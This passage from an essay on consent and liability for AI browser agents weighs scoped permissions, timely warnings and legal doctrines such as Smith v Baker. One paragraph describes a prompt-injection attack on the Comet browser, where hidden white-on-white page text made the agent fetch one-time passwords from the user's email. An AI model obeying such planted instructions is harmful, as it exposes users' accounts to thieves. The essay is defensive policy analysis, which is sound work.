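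That rule would clearly restrain a provider that builds a profile of Carol on purpose. It is less clear how it would apply to an agent that harmlessly reads messages about Carol every day but has a small chance of passing one to a thief. Someone would still have to decide how small that chance must be before it stops counting as harm to her.

Sceptics would go too far if they required consent from everyone exposed to a risk, because nobody could then drive a car. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and we accept this because traffic law limits the danger and compulsory insurance pays for many of the injuries. The driver's own willingness to take the risk doesn't justify imposing it on pedestrians. Similarly, it may be acceptable for agents to read mail from people who haven't agreed, but only if rules, safeguards or compensation cover those people. The user's consent fails most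 decisively here, because better warnings to the user can't justify a risk to others.

### Consent to a site and a task

People who can't judge an attack success rate can often judge a limit on what the agent may do. From a rule such as "The agent may use this shop until it has placed this order", a user can see roughly the worst that a hijacking could do. If the user would accept that result even from an attack that was certain to succeed, the rate hardly matters. If the result would be a catastrophe, the user has a good reason to refuse however low the rate is.

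Such a limit could prevent attacks like the one Vardanyan describes on Perplexity's Comet browser. Security researchers at Brave, a rival browser company, hid instructions in a web page, for instance as white text on a white background. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the instructions could make it fetch one-time passwords from the user's email. Nobody expects a request for a summary to put their email at risk, so permission that covered only the page would have matched the user's expectation and blocked the theft.

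Users already seem to think about risk in terms of what an agent can reach and whether its actions can be undone. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed online posts about OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines. In one large group, posts about risk described the files, credentials and networks the agent could reach, and seldom any harm that had occurred. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said their decisions about permissions depended on scope, task and risk, and that they cared whether they could undo an action. The OpenClaw users and the software practitioners are more technical than most people who use a browser agent.

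*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a permission system called ConLeash that lets people set limits such as "only send emails to addresses at this company". The 16 participants chose a limited permission in 46.3 per cent of decisions with ConLeash, against 13.3 per cent with an ordinary prompt, and rated their consent as better informed. Before the study, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. The sample is tiny and the ratings are self-reported, but the change in behaviour is large.

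*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission chosen in advance may not suit a later situation. A user might let an agent email colleagues while planning a party and forget that permission by the time the agent is handling salary records. Limiting an agent to one site also does little to protect a mailbox if that site is the user's email.

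### Warnings at the moment of risk

A warning that interrupts someone just before a dangerous step has an obvious advantage over a disclaimer they saw last month. Li and colleagues found that 8.6 per cent of people noticed something wrong when given a single disclaimer, compared with 20 per cent of those given a constant reminder on the screen and 25 per cent of those given an alert that stopped the task.

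The alerts helped most where people could easily check the result. They raised detection from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a web search task, but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent in the email task, the one closest to a hijacked inbox. These figures are rough, partly because the paper gives the sizes of the three groups as about 100 people each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. If the alert group had 60 people, about 20 of them did the email task, and the 15 per cent represents three people.

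Some participants also took the warnings as evidence that the system was protecting them. One said that an alert "improved my overall sense of safety". But these alerts appear only after software has found something suspicious, so they don't help with attacks the software misses.

A confirmation that shows what the agent is about to send, and to which new address, doesn't depend on detecting an attack. A user who approves the action has been told what matters about it.

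### Permission and acceptance of the loss

Many people pay by card every day without knowing how often thieves steal card details. This does them little harm, because the law and the card networks limit what they can lose. Defenders of browser agents can fairly ask why users should have to understand attack rates when card users don't have to understand fraud rates.

The comparison with card payments is good, but it depends on the refund for fraud. A shopper who hands over a card consents to a payment, but not to bearing the cost if a thief copies the number. A single click on "I agree" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of consent.

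Courts have long distinguished agreeing to something risky from giving up the right to compensation if it goes wrong. In *Smith v Baker* (1891), a quarry worker knew that a crane was swinging stones over his head and kept working until one fell on him. The House of Lords decided that knowing about the danger didn't mean he had agreed to bear it without compensation. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital made patients give up any claim for negligence before it would admit them. A patient can agree to an operation and keep the right to sue if the surgeon is careless.

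A user's permission makes it legitimate for an agent to open the mailbox and draft a reply. The user needs only a modest understanding to give it, because they know which account they are opening and what they have asked for. Permission to answer email doesn't include permission to send the inbox to a thief. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues strongly that people should be able to delegate their access to agents, but it adds that, under the law of agency, a delegate who exceeds their authority commits a wrong.

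Acceptance of the loss concerns what happens after the agent has gone beyond that permission. It asks much more of users, who would have to know how bad a hijacking could be, have some idea how likely it was, and agree to pay for a failure that they could neither see nor prevent. The five views about who should decide rely on the two kinds of consent to different degrees:

| Who decides | Permission to act | Acceptance of the loss |
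|---|---|---|
| The company | Needed, because the agent enters the user's account | Needed if the terms leave the loss with the user, as they mostly do now |
| The user | Needed | Needed, and it must be informed |
| Whoever pays for the loss | Needed | Not needed for losses that someone else refunds |
| The courts | Needed | Not needed for a claim, though a company may raise it as a defence |
| Public authorities | Needed | Can't excuse a breach of the minimum, but may cover the risk that remains |

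In an American court, a company that argued that a user had accepted the risk would usually have to prove it. Under a note to section 402A of the Restatement, this defence requires that the user discovered the defect, understood the danger and unreasonably went ahead. Knowing only that agents sometimes fail probably wouldn't be enough.

The view that the user decides therefore depends most on the user's consent being valid, because it alone treats that consent as the main justification for the risk. The justification holds in some cases. A user who gives an agent only a prepaid card can accept the loss of whatever is on it, because the money is nobody else's. But someone who connects a mailbox containing ten years of letters can let the agent read them without being able to accept any resulting loss on behalf of the people who wrote them.
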